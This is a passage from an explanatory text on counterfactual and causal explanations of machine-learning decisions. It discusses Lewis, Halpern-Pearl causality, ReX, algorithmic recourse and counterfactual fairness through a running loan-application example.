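Lewis calls this kind of reasoning back-tracking. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that the second argument can be right in a special context. Normally, though, we hold the past fixed, so a counterfactual about how things would have been earlier is true only if they actually were that way.

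On this standard reading, if the bank had approved Ana, her income would still have been 30. In the closest world where she is approved, a small miracle, such as a stray pulse in the bank's computer, turns the refusal into an approval at the last moment. But Ana doesn't want an explanation that says she would have been approved if the computer had malfunctioned.

Lipton thinks Lewis is too strict about backward counterfactuals. In a deterministic world, the same past can lead to a different present only if the laws are different. Lewis must therefore say that if you had not read Lipton's article, the laws of nature would have been different, and Lipton finds this incredible. He adds that Lewis's own account of contrastive explanation needs the past to change. If Lewis had gone to Oxford instead of Monash, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets beforehand. If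 everything had stayed the same until a last-minute miracle put him in Oxford, we couldn't say which of his reasons would have caused that trip.

According to Lipton, when we want an explanation we often hold the laws fixed and ask how the past would have differed. A counterfactual search similarly holds the model fixed and asks how the input would have differed. Lipton's reading seems to fit the search better than Lewis's standard one, but Lipton acknowledges that backward counterfactuals are very indeterminate, because an event can usually fail to happen in many ways. If Johnson had not won the race, he might have trained less, or any of the other runners might have trained more.

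Lipton's solution is to choose a specific foil, which narrows the alternative, for example to Johnson's losing to Christie. The foil can also hold part of the past fixed. When Ana compares herself with Ben, she holds fixed whatever they share, so only their years in the job differ. The comparison selects the alternative, as a distance measure does in a program, and Ana can make it without knowing what is in Ben's file.

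The sentence the bank sends her, "If your income had been 42, you would have been approved", goes forwards from income to decision, as an ordinary counterfactual does. The backward step affects which sentence she gets, but not whether it is true of the model.

### Surgery without a history

Wachter and colleagues say their approach is closer to Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's "miracles". Pearl describes a system with equations, each of which determines one variable from others. To find out what would follow if Ana's income were 42, he removes the equation for income, sets income to 42 and leaves the other equations alone. He doesn't need to explain how Ana came to earn that much. Wachter and colleagues also set values directly, but they treat the features as independent, so a new income can't affect any other feature, as it could in Pearl's method.

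They note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between worlds, and they don't try to settle the matter. They recommend giving several counterfactuals, corresponding to different choices of nearby world. The nearest one might concern a fact that is correct and that the person can't change, while a slightly more distant one would concern something the person could change. They would choose among the candidates partly by what the person can change and how likely the change is in real life.

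### A sentence that covers every nearest input

Some researchers have made the comparison with possible worlds exact. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) treats every possible input as a world and interprets similarity between worlds as distance between inputs. Liu and Lorini do this for yes-or-no features, where the most similar input is the one that shares the most values with the original. They observe that a classifier has only inputs and an output, with no intermediate causes, so disputes about causal chains don't arise.

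In their example, a lender accepts people who are employed and who are either male or own property. Alice is an employed woman who rents her flat, so the lender rejects her. Changing either her gender or her ownership status alone would get her accepted. The two changes are equally small, so under the theory we can't say that she would have been an owner if the lender had accepted her, only that she would have been male or an owner. A program that returned only one of the changes could easily leave out the change of gender, which reveals the discrimination.

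Ignatiev and colleagues turn this into a type of explanation. They find the smallest number of changed features that can produce another output, collect every input that does so with that many changes, and join them all with "or":

Explanation = input 1 or input 2 or … or input n

They illustrate it with a classifier that has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either 0 or 1. It returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The input to explain is (1, 0, 0), for which it returns 0.

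| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Features changed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | none | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | x₁ | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | x₂ | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | x₃ | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | x₁ and x₂ | 0 |

Two of the three inputs at a distance of one give an output of 1, so the explanation is "(1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1)". Leaving out the values they share with the original shortens this to "if x₂ or x₃ had been 1, the output would have been 1". This is not a general rule, since x₂ is 1 in the last row and the output is still 0. The counterfactual is true anyway, because that input differs from the original in two features and so is not among the nearest.

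It matters that the alternatives are equally near. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example by Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen about the Second World War. If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it may well have joined the Axis. But it doesn't follow that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. A bank could mislead Ana in the same way. With the original deviations, an income of 42 is 1.2 away from her and having no debts is 1.25 away. "If your income had been 42 or you had had no debts, you would have been approved" is true on the similarity theory, because the nearest input that fits the "if" clause has the higher income. Ana would naturally conclude that clearing her debts would have been enough, which is false. Ignatiev and colleagues' explanation avoids this problem because every alternative in it changes the output.

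### Why the full sentence can be too long

The number of nearest inputs can grow very quickly. Suppose a lender has 20 yes-or-no criteria and approves anyone who meets at least three, and an applicant meets none. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 criteria, and all are equally near alternatives. We can summarise them as "any three", but a program that joins inputs with "or" would have to list all 1,140. Most models don't follow a rule that can be summarised so briefly.

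In Ignatiev and colleagues' tests on ensembles of decision trees, the searches that finished within five minutes found a median of 19 nearest inputs and an average of 118. A program can try to shorten the list, but only after finding all the inputs, and finding the shortest equivalent is itself very hard.

If features can take any numerical value, the list of nearest inputs may be infinite. When distance is the number of features changed, Ana's nearest inputs include every income from 42 upwards and every length of employment from five years upwards. For her bank, one useful sentence covers these: "If your income had been at least 42, or you had been in your job for at least five years, you would have been approved." There may be no such summary for a neural network's boundary. Counting features also treats an income of a million as no further from Ana's than an income of 42, so the sentence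 is short partly because the measure ignores the size of a change.

### Is a distance just another context?

A defender of nearest-input methods can reply that similarity always depends on context, as Lewis himself says. We might say that Caesar, in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb if we imagine him with modern knowledge, or catapults if we imagine him with his own, and either can be right in a suitable conversation. Lewis's ranking describes only the standard way of resolving the vagueness of similarity, so a programmer who chooses a distance measure could be resolving it in another way.

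This reply works fairly well for one use that Wachter and colleagues describe, checking a file for mistakes. If a clerk typed 30 when Ana's income was 42, correcting it would not affect her years in the job, so it makes sense to treat the features as independent. Adding up the scaled changes then amounts to assuming that the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. With deviations of 10, 3 and 4, an error of three years would be about 1.2 times as probable as an error of 12 in income (e^−1.0 ÷ e^−1.2). The nearest input is then the most probable correction that would reverse the decision. The bank should still base the scales on how often clerks make errors of each size, since the spread among applicants is a poor substitute.

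For other purposes the reply is weaker. Lewis says we must use what we know about counterfactuals to discover the right similarity relation, "not the other way around". He could test his ranking against the sentence about Nixon because he already took that sentence to be true. A programmer, by contrast, picks the distance measure first and accepts whatever counterfactual it produces. Running the model shows that an income of 42 would have been enough, but no similar test shows that if the bank had approved Ana, she would have had a higher income rather than more years in the job.

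The people in a conversation also normally set its context. Lewis observes that when someone offers a back-tracking argument, cooperative listeners adjust their standards to give it a chance of being right. Ana can't adjust hers to fit the letter if it doesn't mention a distance. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that choosing different worlds can change whether a counterfactual is true, and that a psychological theory of how people imagine alternatives can't settle which choice is ethically right. The bank could at least tell Ana what its measure treats as a small change, so she can judge whether it suits her question.

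## Which features actually caused the decision?

Ana's debts took 10 points off her score, but clearing them would not have got her the loan. Whether they helped to cause the refusal depends on what we mean by a cause. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Ana's income of 30 passes this test, because she would have got the loan with 42. Her two years in the job also pass, but her debts do not. The test is easy to run on a model, since it only takes a valid counterfactual that changes one feature, but it misses some obvious causes.

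### Two causes at once

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match. If either alone was enough, the forest would have burned without the other, so neither passes the but-for test, even though the fire had a cause.

In another standard case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test too, even though it plainly broke the bottle. A better definition has to include the lightning, the match and Suzy's throw, and exclude Billy's.

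### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed such a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions define actual causes, which are causes of one particular outcome, using a structural causal model, a set of equations that link variables. For Ana, the variables are her three features and the decision, and the equation for the decision is the bank's formula. Changing a variable means setting its value from outside the model. Pearl calls this kind of intervention surgery.

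A set of values X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under certain permitted circumstances, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.)

The versions differ only in the second condition. In the original version, we can set some of the other variables to any values they could have had, and the condition holds if the outcome would then depend on X. If we suppose the arsonist dropped no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

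This alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, because whether the bottle broke would depend on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. The original version therefore also requires that, with X unchanged, the outcome still occurs in the supposed circumstances even if we restore any of the remaining variables to their actual values. One of those variables is whether Billy's rock hit the bottle, which it did not. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and restore that fact, the bottle stays intact even though Billy throws, so his throw fails this requirement.

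The 2005 update requires the outcome to occur even if we make only some of the supposed changes. It deals with a case in which A loads a gun for B, who never fires it, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original version counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The update does not count it as a cause, because the prisoner lives if we suppose only that C doesn't shoot.

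The modified version is simpler. We may hold other variables at their actual values, but we may not change them. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives without her throw. In the fire example, we can no longer test the lightning by supposing there was no match, so the lightning and the match together form one cause, and each is only part of it.

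| Case | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning and match, both needed for the fire | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Lightning and match, either enough | Each is a cause | Each is part of one cause |
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A loads the gun that B never fires | Cause | Not a cause |
| A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, and the drinker survives | Cause | Part of a cause, together with the absence of poison |

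Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two, but the reverse does not hold. The bodyguard example shows why some people think the original definition counts too many things as causes. The earlier *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had concluded that equations alone are not enough to determine causes, and added information about what is normal. With this information, we can rule out hypothetical circumstances that are less normal than what happened. Halpern admits that there is no convincing way to prove any one definition right.

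### Did Ana's debts cause the refusal?

Under the original version, Ana's debts caused the decision, because if her income had been 32, the bank would have refused her with debts of 5 and approved her with none.

Under the modified version, her debts are not part of a cause. With her income and years held at their actual values, clearing her debts doesn't change the decision. Changing her income and debts together can get her the loan, but changing her income alone can too, so the pair fails the third condition. When features feed directly into the output, as they do here, the causes under the modified version are exactly the contrastive sets that logic-based programs compute. For Ana, these are {income} and {years}.

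Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to grade causes:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A variable that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

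| Ana's feature | But-for test | Original version | Responsibility (original) | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 30 | Passes | Cause | 1 | Cause |
| 2 years in job | Passes | Cause | 1 | Cause |
| Debts of 5 | Fails | Cause | 1/2 | No part of a cause |

Halpern considers a case with the same structure. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the first company is a cause. Under the original, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. Similarly, if the only options on the bank's form were incomes of 30 or 42 and 2 or 5 years in the job, Ana's debts could never be decisive and would no longer be a cause. Halpern isn't sure which answer is right, but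 notes that the law would typically count the second company as a contributor.

One objection to the original version concerns an election in which A beats B by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the two votes for B become causes of A's victory, because they could have gone to C in a closer race. This result is strange, but it gives little reason to exclude Ana's debts. The votes for B helped A only by not going to C, whereas the debts lowered Ana's score.

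The formula would return the same result in every case under both versions, but they differ on whether a feature counts as a cause when the others were already enough for a refusal. Even if a letter lists Ana's debts as a cause, paying them off may not get her the loan, and they may matter even if the letter leaves them out. She should ask what else would have to change for paying them off to be enough.

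The choice of definition matters more if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose she had lost those 10 points because of her nationality. Under the modified version, her nationality would still not be part of the cause of the refusal, so the original version seems better suited to such a complaint.

### What a degree of responsibility leaves out

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies the same formula to the feature values of any classifier, including one whose workings are hidden. The resulting scores don't measure the size of an effect, although they look like feature weights. Ana's income and years in the job both score 1, even though a year in the job adds four points and a thousand euros of income adds only one. The scores also aren't shares of a total, since Ana's add up to 2.5.

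*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out another gap in the formula, which considers only the smallest group of changes that includes a feature. Suppose a lender requires a permanent job and either a home or a guarantor, and an applicant has none of the three. The applicant would qualify with the job and either of the other two, so all three features have a responsibility of 1/2, even though only the job is necessary.

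Chockler and Halpern also define blame as the average responsibility across the situations a person thought possible before acting. Suppose that when Ana borrowed the money, she thought the bank's threshold was equally likely to be 36 or 40. At 36, her debts would decide the case and have a responsibility of 1. At 40, they would have none under the modified version, so the blame for her borrowing is the average, 1/2. Halpern suggests that blame may handle the second polluter better.

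### Miller's contrastive version

These definitions explain why the bank refused Ana, but they don't include a foil. Miller adds one by restating Lipton's difference condition in terms of Halpern's modified definition. Miller calls a question "alternative" if its foil is hypothetical and "congruent" if it compares Ana with an actual case, such as Ben's.

In both, a contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same features. For a congruent question, the first value must be part of a cause of the fact, and the second must be part of a cause of the other outcome. The two values must differ, and the pair must include as many features as these conditions allow. When Ana asks about Ben, the answer is the pair "2 years, 5 years". The pair leaves out income because Ana and Ben have the same income.

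The definition also gives a clear answer about Dev, who has Ana's income but five years in the job and no debts. Ana's debts are not part of any cause of her refusal, so they can't be the first half of a pair. That leaves only years in the job. If the models differ as well as the inputs, Miller lets the pair include the models' equations, which covers the case where Ana's score stayed the same and the bank raised its threshold.

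An alternative question has no second case, so Miller requires the second value to be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation. "An income of 30 rather than 42" meets this requirement. Read literally, the requirement also allows "30 rather than 35", because if Ana had four years in the job, 35 would get her the loan and 30 would not. But that explanation omits the extra years, which she would also need to know about.

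Miller then distinguishes a cause from an explanation, which must also tell the listener something they were unsure of. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found that Miller's definition of explanation inherits problems from Halpern and Pearl's first definition. That definition requires the listener to regard the outcome as certain, so it provides no explanation of a fire to someone who considers every combination of lightning and a dropped match possible, including neither. In other cases, its explanations include irrelevant details, such as whether someone dropped a match when lightning alone was enough to start the fire.

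McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements. One uses Halpern's later definition of explanation, under which lightning or the match explains the fire. The other uses a definition by Borner, who objects that Halpern's can leave out too much. Suppose a match starts a fire only if someone has spilled benzine, and the listener knows that nobody would have dropped a match unless benzine was there. Halpern's definition allows "because of the match", since a perfect reasoner could infer the benzine, but Borner's requires mentioning it. For letters to loan applicants, Borner's assumption that people may not make such inferences seems more realistic.

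### Explaining image classifiers

The largest application of these ideas to neural networks is in image classification. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; newest version June 2026) presents a program called ReX. The paper's model has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value covers it. The output variable is 1 if the network gives the masked picture the same label as the original. The model assumes that pixels don't affect one another, which is reasonable because covering one doesn't change the others.

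An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when all the others are masked. This is a weaker guarantee than that of Ana's sufficient set, {income, years}, which ensures a refusal whatever her debts are. Even so, finding an exact explanation would take far too long for a real picture, so ReX approximates one:

1. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the network with each combination of them visible.
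2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles it has to mask before this one decides the label.
3. It divides the responsible rectangles in the same way, stopping when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results.
5. Starting with a fully masked picture, it reveals the most responsible pixels first until the original label returns.

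Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three networks and four sets of pictures. Most of those tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied the last step to every tool's ranking. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture that had to be visible.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's inner layers) | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
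| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels for every network and set of pictures, and took about six seconds per picture. The researchers' overall figure of 3% to 5% doesn't fit ViT, for which the averages ranged from 14% to 22%. They also measured how quickly each network's confidence rose as pixels appeared in order of rank. ReX usually did best on this test, but LIME did better with ViT on all four sets of pictures. None of these tests measured whether the explanations help people.

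Many pictures have several separate explanations. In one photograph of a starfish, ReX found four sets of pixels that were each enough for the label. As in the forest fire example, masking any one set would not change the label, because the others would still be enough to produce it. A but-for test on one set at a time could therefore find no cause.

The main weakness is the masking. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that virtually every masked picture is unlike the network's training data. A few visible pixels may therefore be enough to produce the classification against one masking value but not against a natural background. It is also hard to say which pixels explain an absence, such as "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that Halpern's full definition of explanation can handle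 such outputs, partly because it lets people restrict the alternatives they consider.

### Genuine but incomplete causes

In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2023) asks whether ordinary counterfactual explanations identify causes. Baron uses James Woodward's test, under which a feature is a direct cause of the output if some intervention on it changes the output while all the other features stay fixed. If a counterfactual changes several features, Baron treats the group as a single variable and each feature as part of a cause.

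Baron concludes that the standard methods always give some causal information, because a valid counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that changes the output. But they can't guarantee complete information, because they report only the nearest changes. For example, if Ana's nearest counterfactual changes only her years in the job, it omits her income, which is just as much a cause.

The omission could be deliberate. Baron imagines a bank whose model uses race. The bank designs its distance measure so that changing an applicant's race always counts as a bigger change than any other that would reverse the decision. When Alex applies, every counterfactual the bank sends him is true, but none mentions race. The bank could hide its use of race just as well by considering only counterfactuals that keep race fixed. Someone deciding whether to contest a decision therefore needs to know that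 the explanation leaves out no cause.

Baron proposes giving people two lists. One contains every cause and part of a cause, perhaps in a searchable database, and the other contains counterfactuals chosen as practical advice. With 20 features, there are more than a million possible groups of features to check, and Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible.

The proposal also needs a stricter account of parts of causes, since Baron's has nothing like Halpern and Pearl's third condition. If the bank recorded shoe sizes, changing Ana's income and shoe size together would get her the loan, so her shoe size would count as part of a cause. This matters in practice because Ignatiev and colleagues found that DiCE's counterfactuals sometimes change features unnecessarily. Adding the third condition would remove shoe size from the list, but it would also remove Ana's debts. A better rule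 might be to require a specific combination of new values in which every change is needed. An income of 32 with no debts meets that requirement, so the rule would keep her debts on the list and exclude her shoe size, which no combination needs.

### When one cause masks another

McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes a lender that rejects an applicant and explains that their employment contract is too short. The lender doesn't say that its system would have rejected them anyway because of their ethnicity. The explanation falsely suggests that a longer contract would help, and it hides the discrimination.

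McDonnell recommends asking why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them. Contract length can't be the whole answer, because a longer contract would not have led to acceptance. A program that checks its counterfactuals by running the model would also show this. It would have to change both contract length and ethnicity, unless someone had set it to hold ethnicity fixed.

Including the system's internal steps in the causal model could make the discrimination harder to see. Suppose the program checks the contract first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. The contract is then like Suzy's rock and ethnicity like Billy's. If the causal model includes the order of the checks, ethnicity is not a cause under any of Halpern and Pearl's versions, because the program never checked it. If the model includes only the inputs and the output, the case is like the forest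 fire, and ethnicity is a cause under the original version and part of a cause under the modified version. The more detailed model is more accurate about what happened to this applicant, but the simpler one gives them better grounds for a complaint.

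## Are the counterfactuals about the model or about the world?

"If your income had been 42, you would have been approved" is true of the bank's model by arithmetic. Whether it is true of the world depends on how Ana would have come to earn 42. If she had taken a new job, for example, her years would have reset to 0 and the bank would have refused her again. She would have needed an income of 50 in the new job, because 50 + 0 − 10 = 40.

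Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactuals as claims about the model. They describe them as statements about a system's "beliefs", which need not match reality, so making one doesn't require knowing what causes what. But they also suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career to keep the counterfactual realistic, which requires the causal knowledge their method was meant to avoid.

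### From features to actions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that people make when they treat such explanations as advice. The main one is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. But people increase their income by changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working more hours, and these actions can affect other features too. In the paper's example, a lender considers income and length of employment, as Ana's bank does. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job loses length of employment and may still fall short. An applicant who waits for a raise gains length of employment, so a smaller raise is enough. The figures below are for Ana, with debts of 5.

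| What Ana does | Years in job when she reapplies | Income she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a new employer | 0 | 50 |
| Gets a raise now | 2 | 42 |
| Gets a raise in a year | 3 | 38 |
| Gets a raise in two years | 4 | 34 |
| Waits three years without a raise | 5 | 30 |

A letter that mentions only Ana's income therefore understates the income she would need if she changed jobs and overstates what she would need if she got a raise later in her current job. She may not know that the bank considers her years in the job, so she may not take them into account when deciding whether to leave.

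Another assumption is that the spread of the data makes features comparable, but the spread doesn't reflect how much money, effort or time a particular applicant would need to make a change. Lenders also assume that they can ignore the rest of a person's life, but someone who needs the better health insurance that comes with a new job should not stay in the old one to satisfy a lender. The remaining assumptions are that the model is stable, that going further in the recommended direction never hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. But a borrower who would accept only a low interest rate learns little from a counterfactual that would get her a loan at a high one.

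A lender that knew about applicants' health, families and plans could give better advice. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

### Recourse through interventions

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) addresses the assumption about actions by searching for actions instead of feature values. The method needs the classifier, the person's features, a list of feasible actions with the effort each one takes, and a structural causal model of how the features affect one another. Each action is an intervention whose effects can spread to other features.

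Suppose Ana's employer adds 2 to her income for each year she stays:

Income = 2 × years in job + personal component

The method predicts the effect of staying two more years in three steps:

1. **Abduction** works out what the equation leaves open about Ana. Her income of 30 includes 4 for her two years, so her personal component is 26.
2. **Action** sets her years in the job to 4.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on them. Her income becomes 8 + 26 = 34, and her score becomes 34 + 16 − 10 = 40.

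Ana would get the loan after two years, but a counterfactual that changes only her years in the job would have her wait three. The program looks for the set of actions that takes the least effort and whose predicted result is an approval. It counts the effort of the actions themselves but not of the changes that follow from them.

In the researchers' example, a lender requires salary plus five times bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The resulting profile is further from the original than the nearest counterfactual is, but the change the applicant has to make is about half as large, measured as a share of the feature's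 range.

Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on 50 people from a German credit dataset. Following the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average than following their method's advice when the classifier was logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. Their method advised waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

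The interventions were almost certain to do at least as well as the counterfactuals in this comparison, because the program picks the least burdensome action that works, and its options include any workable advice from a counterfactual. The size of the gap depends on causal equations that the researchers fitted by linear regression, and on a measure of burden that puts years of waiting on the same scale as dollars borrowed.

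Advice from a counterfactual can also fail. A farming team might move its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude, but the move also lowers the temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual generally produces the intended feature values only if those features don't affect other features.

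A causal model also separates features that people can't change directly from features that can't change at all. Nobody can directly set their credit score, but it may rise when they save more, so the program should let it change without recommending that people change it. The published method assumes that each action sets one feature. Karimi and colleagues mention that a new job changes both income and length of employment, and leave such cases to later work. For Ana, we could add a variable for her employer that affects both.

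### When the causal equations are unknown

In practice, hardly anyone knows the true causal equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that without them nobody can, in general, guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features. More data would not solve this, even data from experiments. Imagine a trial in which half the people who take a training course get a raise, and so do half of those who don't. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may help half the people and harm the other half. Both possibilities fit the trial results, but they differ in what the course would have done for a particular person.

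The researchers propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. One weights many possible equations by how well they fit the data and predicts a range of results for the person. The other estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. With both methods, the researchers prefer actions that clear the threshold by a safety margin. They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants, whose true equations they knew. The table shows how often the advice worked.

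| Basis of the advice | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted set of linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| One fitted set of curved equations | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The failures probably happened because the advice requiring the smallest changes aims for the decision boundary, where a small error in the predicted effects leads to another refusal. The safer advice required larger changes. With the linear classifier, the changes were about 50% larger when the advice was based on similar people than when it came from one set of equations.

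Even these methods started from a correct diagram of which features affect which, and assumed that no hidden factor influenced several features at once. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cautions that causal methods don't simply fix explanations, because every causal claim rests on assumptions of this kind, which are often hard to meet in deep learning.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

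Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, also use a causal model of the world, but they report probabilities instead of a changed profile. Their system, LEWIS, takes its name from David Lewis. It compares a higher value of a feature with a lower one:

Sufficiency = the probability that a refused applicant with the lower value would have got an approval with the higher one

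Necessity = the probability that an approved applicant with the higher value would have got a refusal with the lower one

In one example, a lender refuses Maeve a loan. The purpose of her loan has a sufficiency of 28%, meaning that she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan gets his loan, and his credit history has a necessity of 53%, meaning that he would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse history.

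Suppose a bank's applicants have all been in their jobs for either two or five years. The bank approves 20% of the two-year group and 60% of the five-year group, and the groups are otherwise alike. If more years never hurt, giving 100 two-year applicants three more years would raise the number of approvals from 20 to 60. That would help 40 of the 80 who were refused, so sufficiency is 50%. In the five-year group, 40 of every 60 approved applicants needed the extra years, so necessity is 67%. If more years could hurt some people, the data would fit any sufficiency from 50% to 75%.

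LEWIS therefore needs past decisions and a causal diagram, but not the equations. When the groups differ, the diagram shows which differences to adjust for. For recourse, LEWIS searches for the easiest intervention whose sufficiency reaches a chosen level.

LEWIS can also score features that the model never receives. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices based on how close customers lived to competitors' stores. People on low incomes tended to live further away, so the pricing put them at a disadvantage. Income was not an input, so changing the inputs could not have revealed its role. If the causal diagram shows that income affects where people live, LEWIS can measure income's influence on the price.

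### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

An action that gets someone approved may not change what the model is trying to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which is a better decision, from improvement, which is a better underlying outcome. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to predict which untested visitors have Covid. Cough drops may hide a symptom and get a visitor in, but they don't affect whether the visitor is infected. Vaccination does lower the risk of infection. Ana could similarly clear her recorded debts with an informal loan from her family. With an income of 32 she would then get the bank's loan, though she would owe as much as before.

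The hospital could make its model rely less on symptoms, but symptoms are good predictors, so the model might become less accurate. König and colleagues change the advice instead. Their method finds the cheapest action that gives the person a chosen probability of improvement. This rules out cough drops, because symptoms are an effect of infection and not a cause. If the model's predictions stay accurate on average after people act, improvement also makes acceptance likely:

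Probability of acceptance ≥ (probability of improvement − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a 95% chance of improvement and a decision threshold of 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.45 / 0.5 = 90%.

The researchers compared methods on four datasets with known causal structure. On the three where gaming the model was possible and worthwhile, nearest counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' interventions led to almost no improvement. When the model predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only that people polish their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for example by recording more code changes. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes much more effort. It had the advantage of using the true causal model, which a real employer would not know.

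Improvement matters to the bank, but Ana might reasonably prefer the easier route. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified if a model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also say that people who want to contest a decision need to know what the model relied on, so advice about improvement is not enough for them.

### Counterfactuals about race and gender

We might test whether a decision was discriminatory by asking whether it would have been different if the person had belonged to another race. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart object to treating race or gender as something we can change while everything else stays the same. They consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To evaluate it, we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race, and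 whether that makes sense depends on what race is.

If race were a biological trait, we could perhaps imagine changing it alone, but scientists and philosophers have widely challenged that view. Racial sceptics think races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think history and power relations created racial categories, so if Nora were not Latina, she would have had a different place in society, and much else about her life could have been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that changing only her race seems to require the biological view, which they reject.

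Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They reply that experimenters can vary how people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no universally agreed perception of race to vary. Their answer seems hasty, since an experimenter could change the name on an application and see whether the decision changes, without settling what race is.

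Another reply is that the counterfactual may concern only the model. König and colleagues imagine someone turned away from an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. They recommend telling this person that the predicted risk would have been lower with a different country in the record. We can confirm this by running the model, whatever we think about nationality or race, and the explanation gives the person grounds for a complaint.

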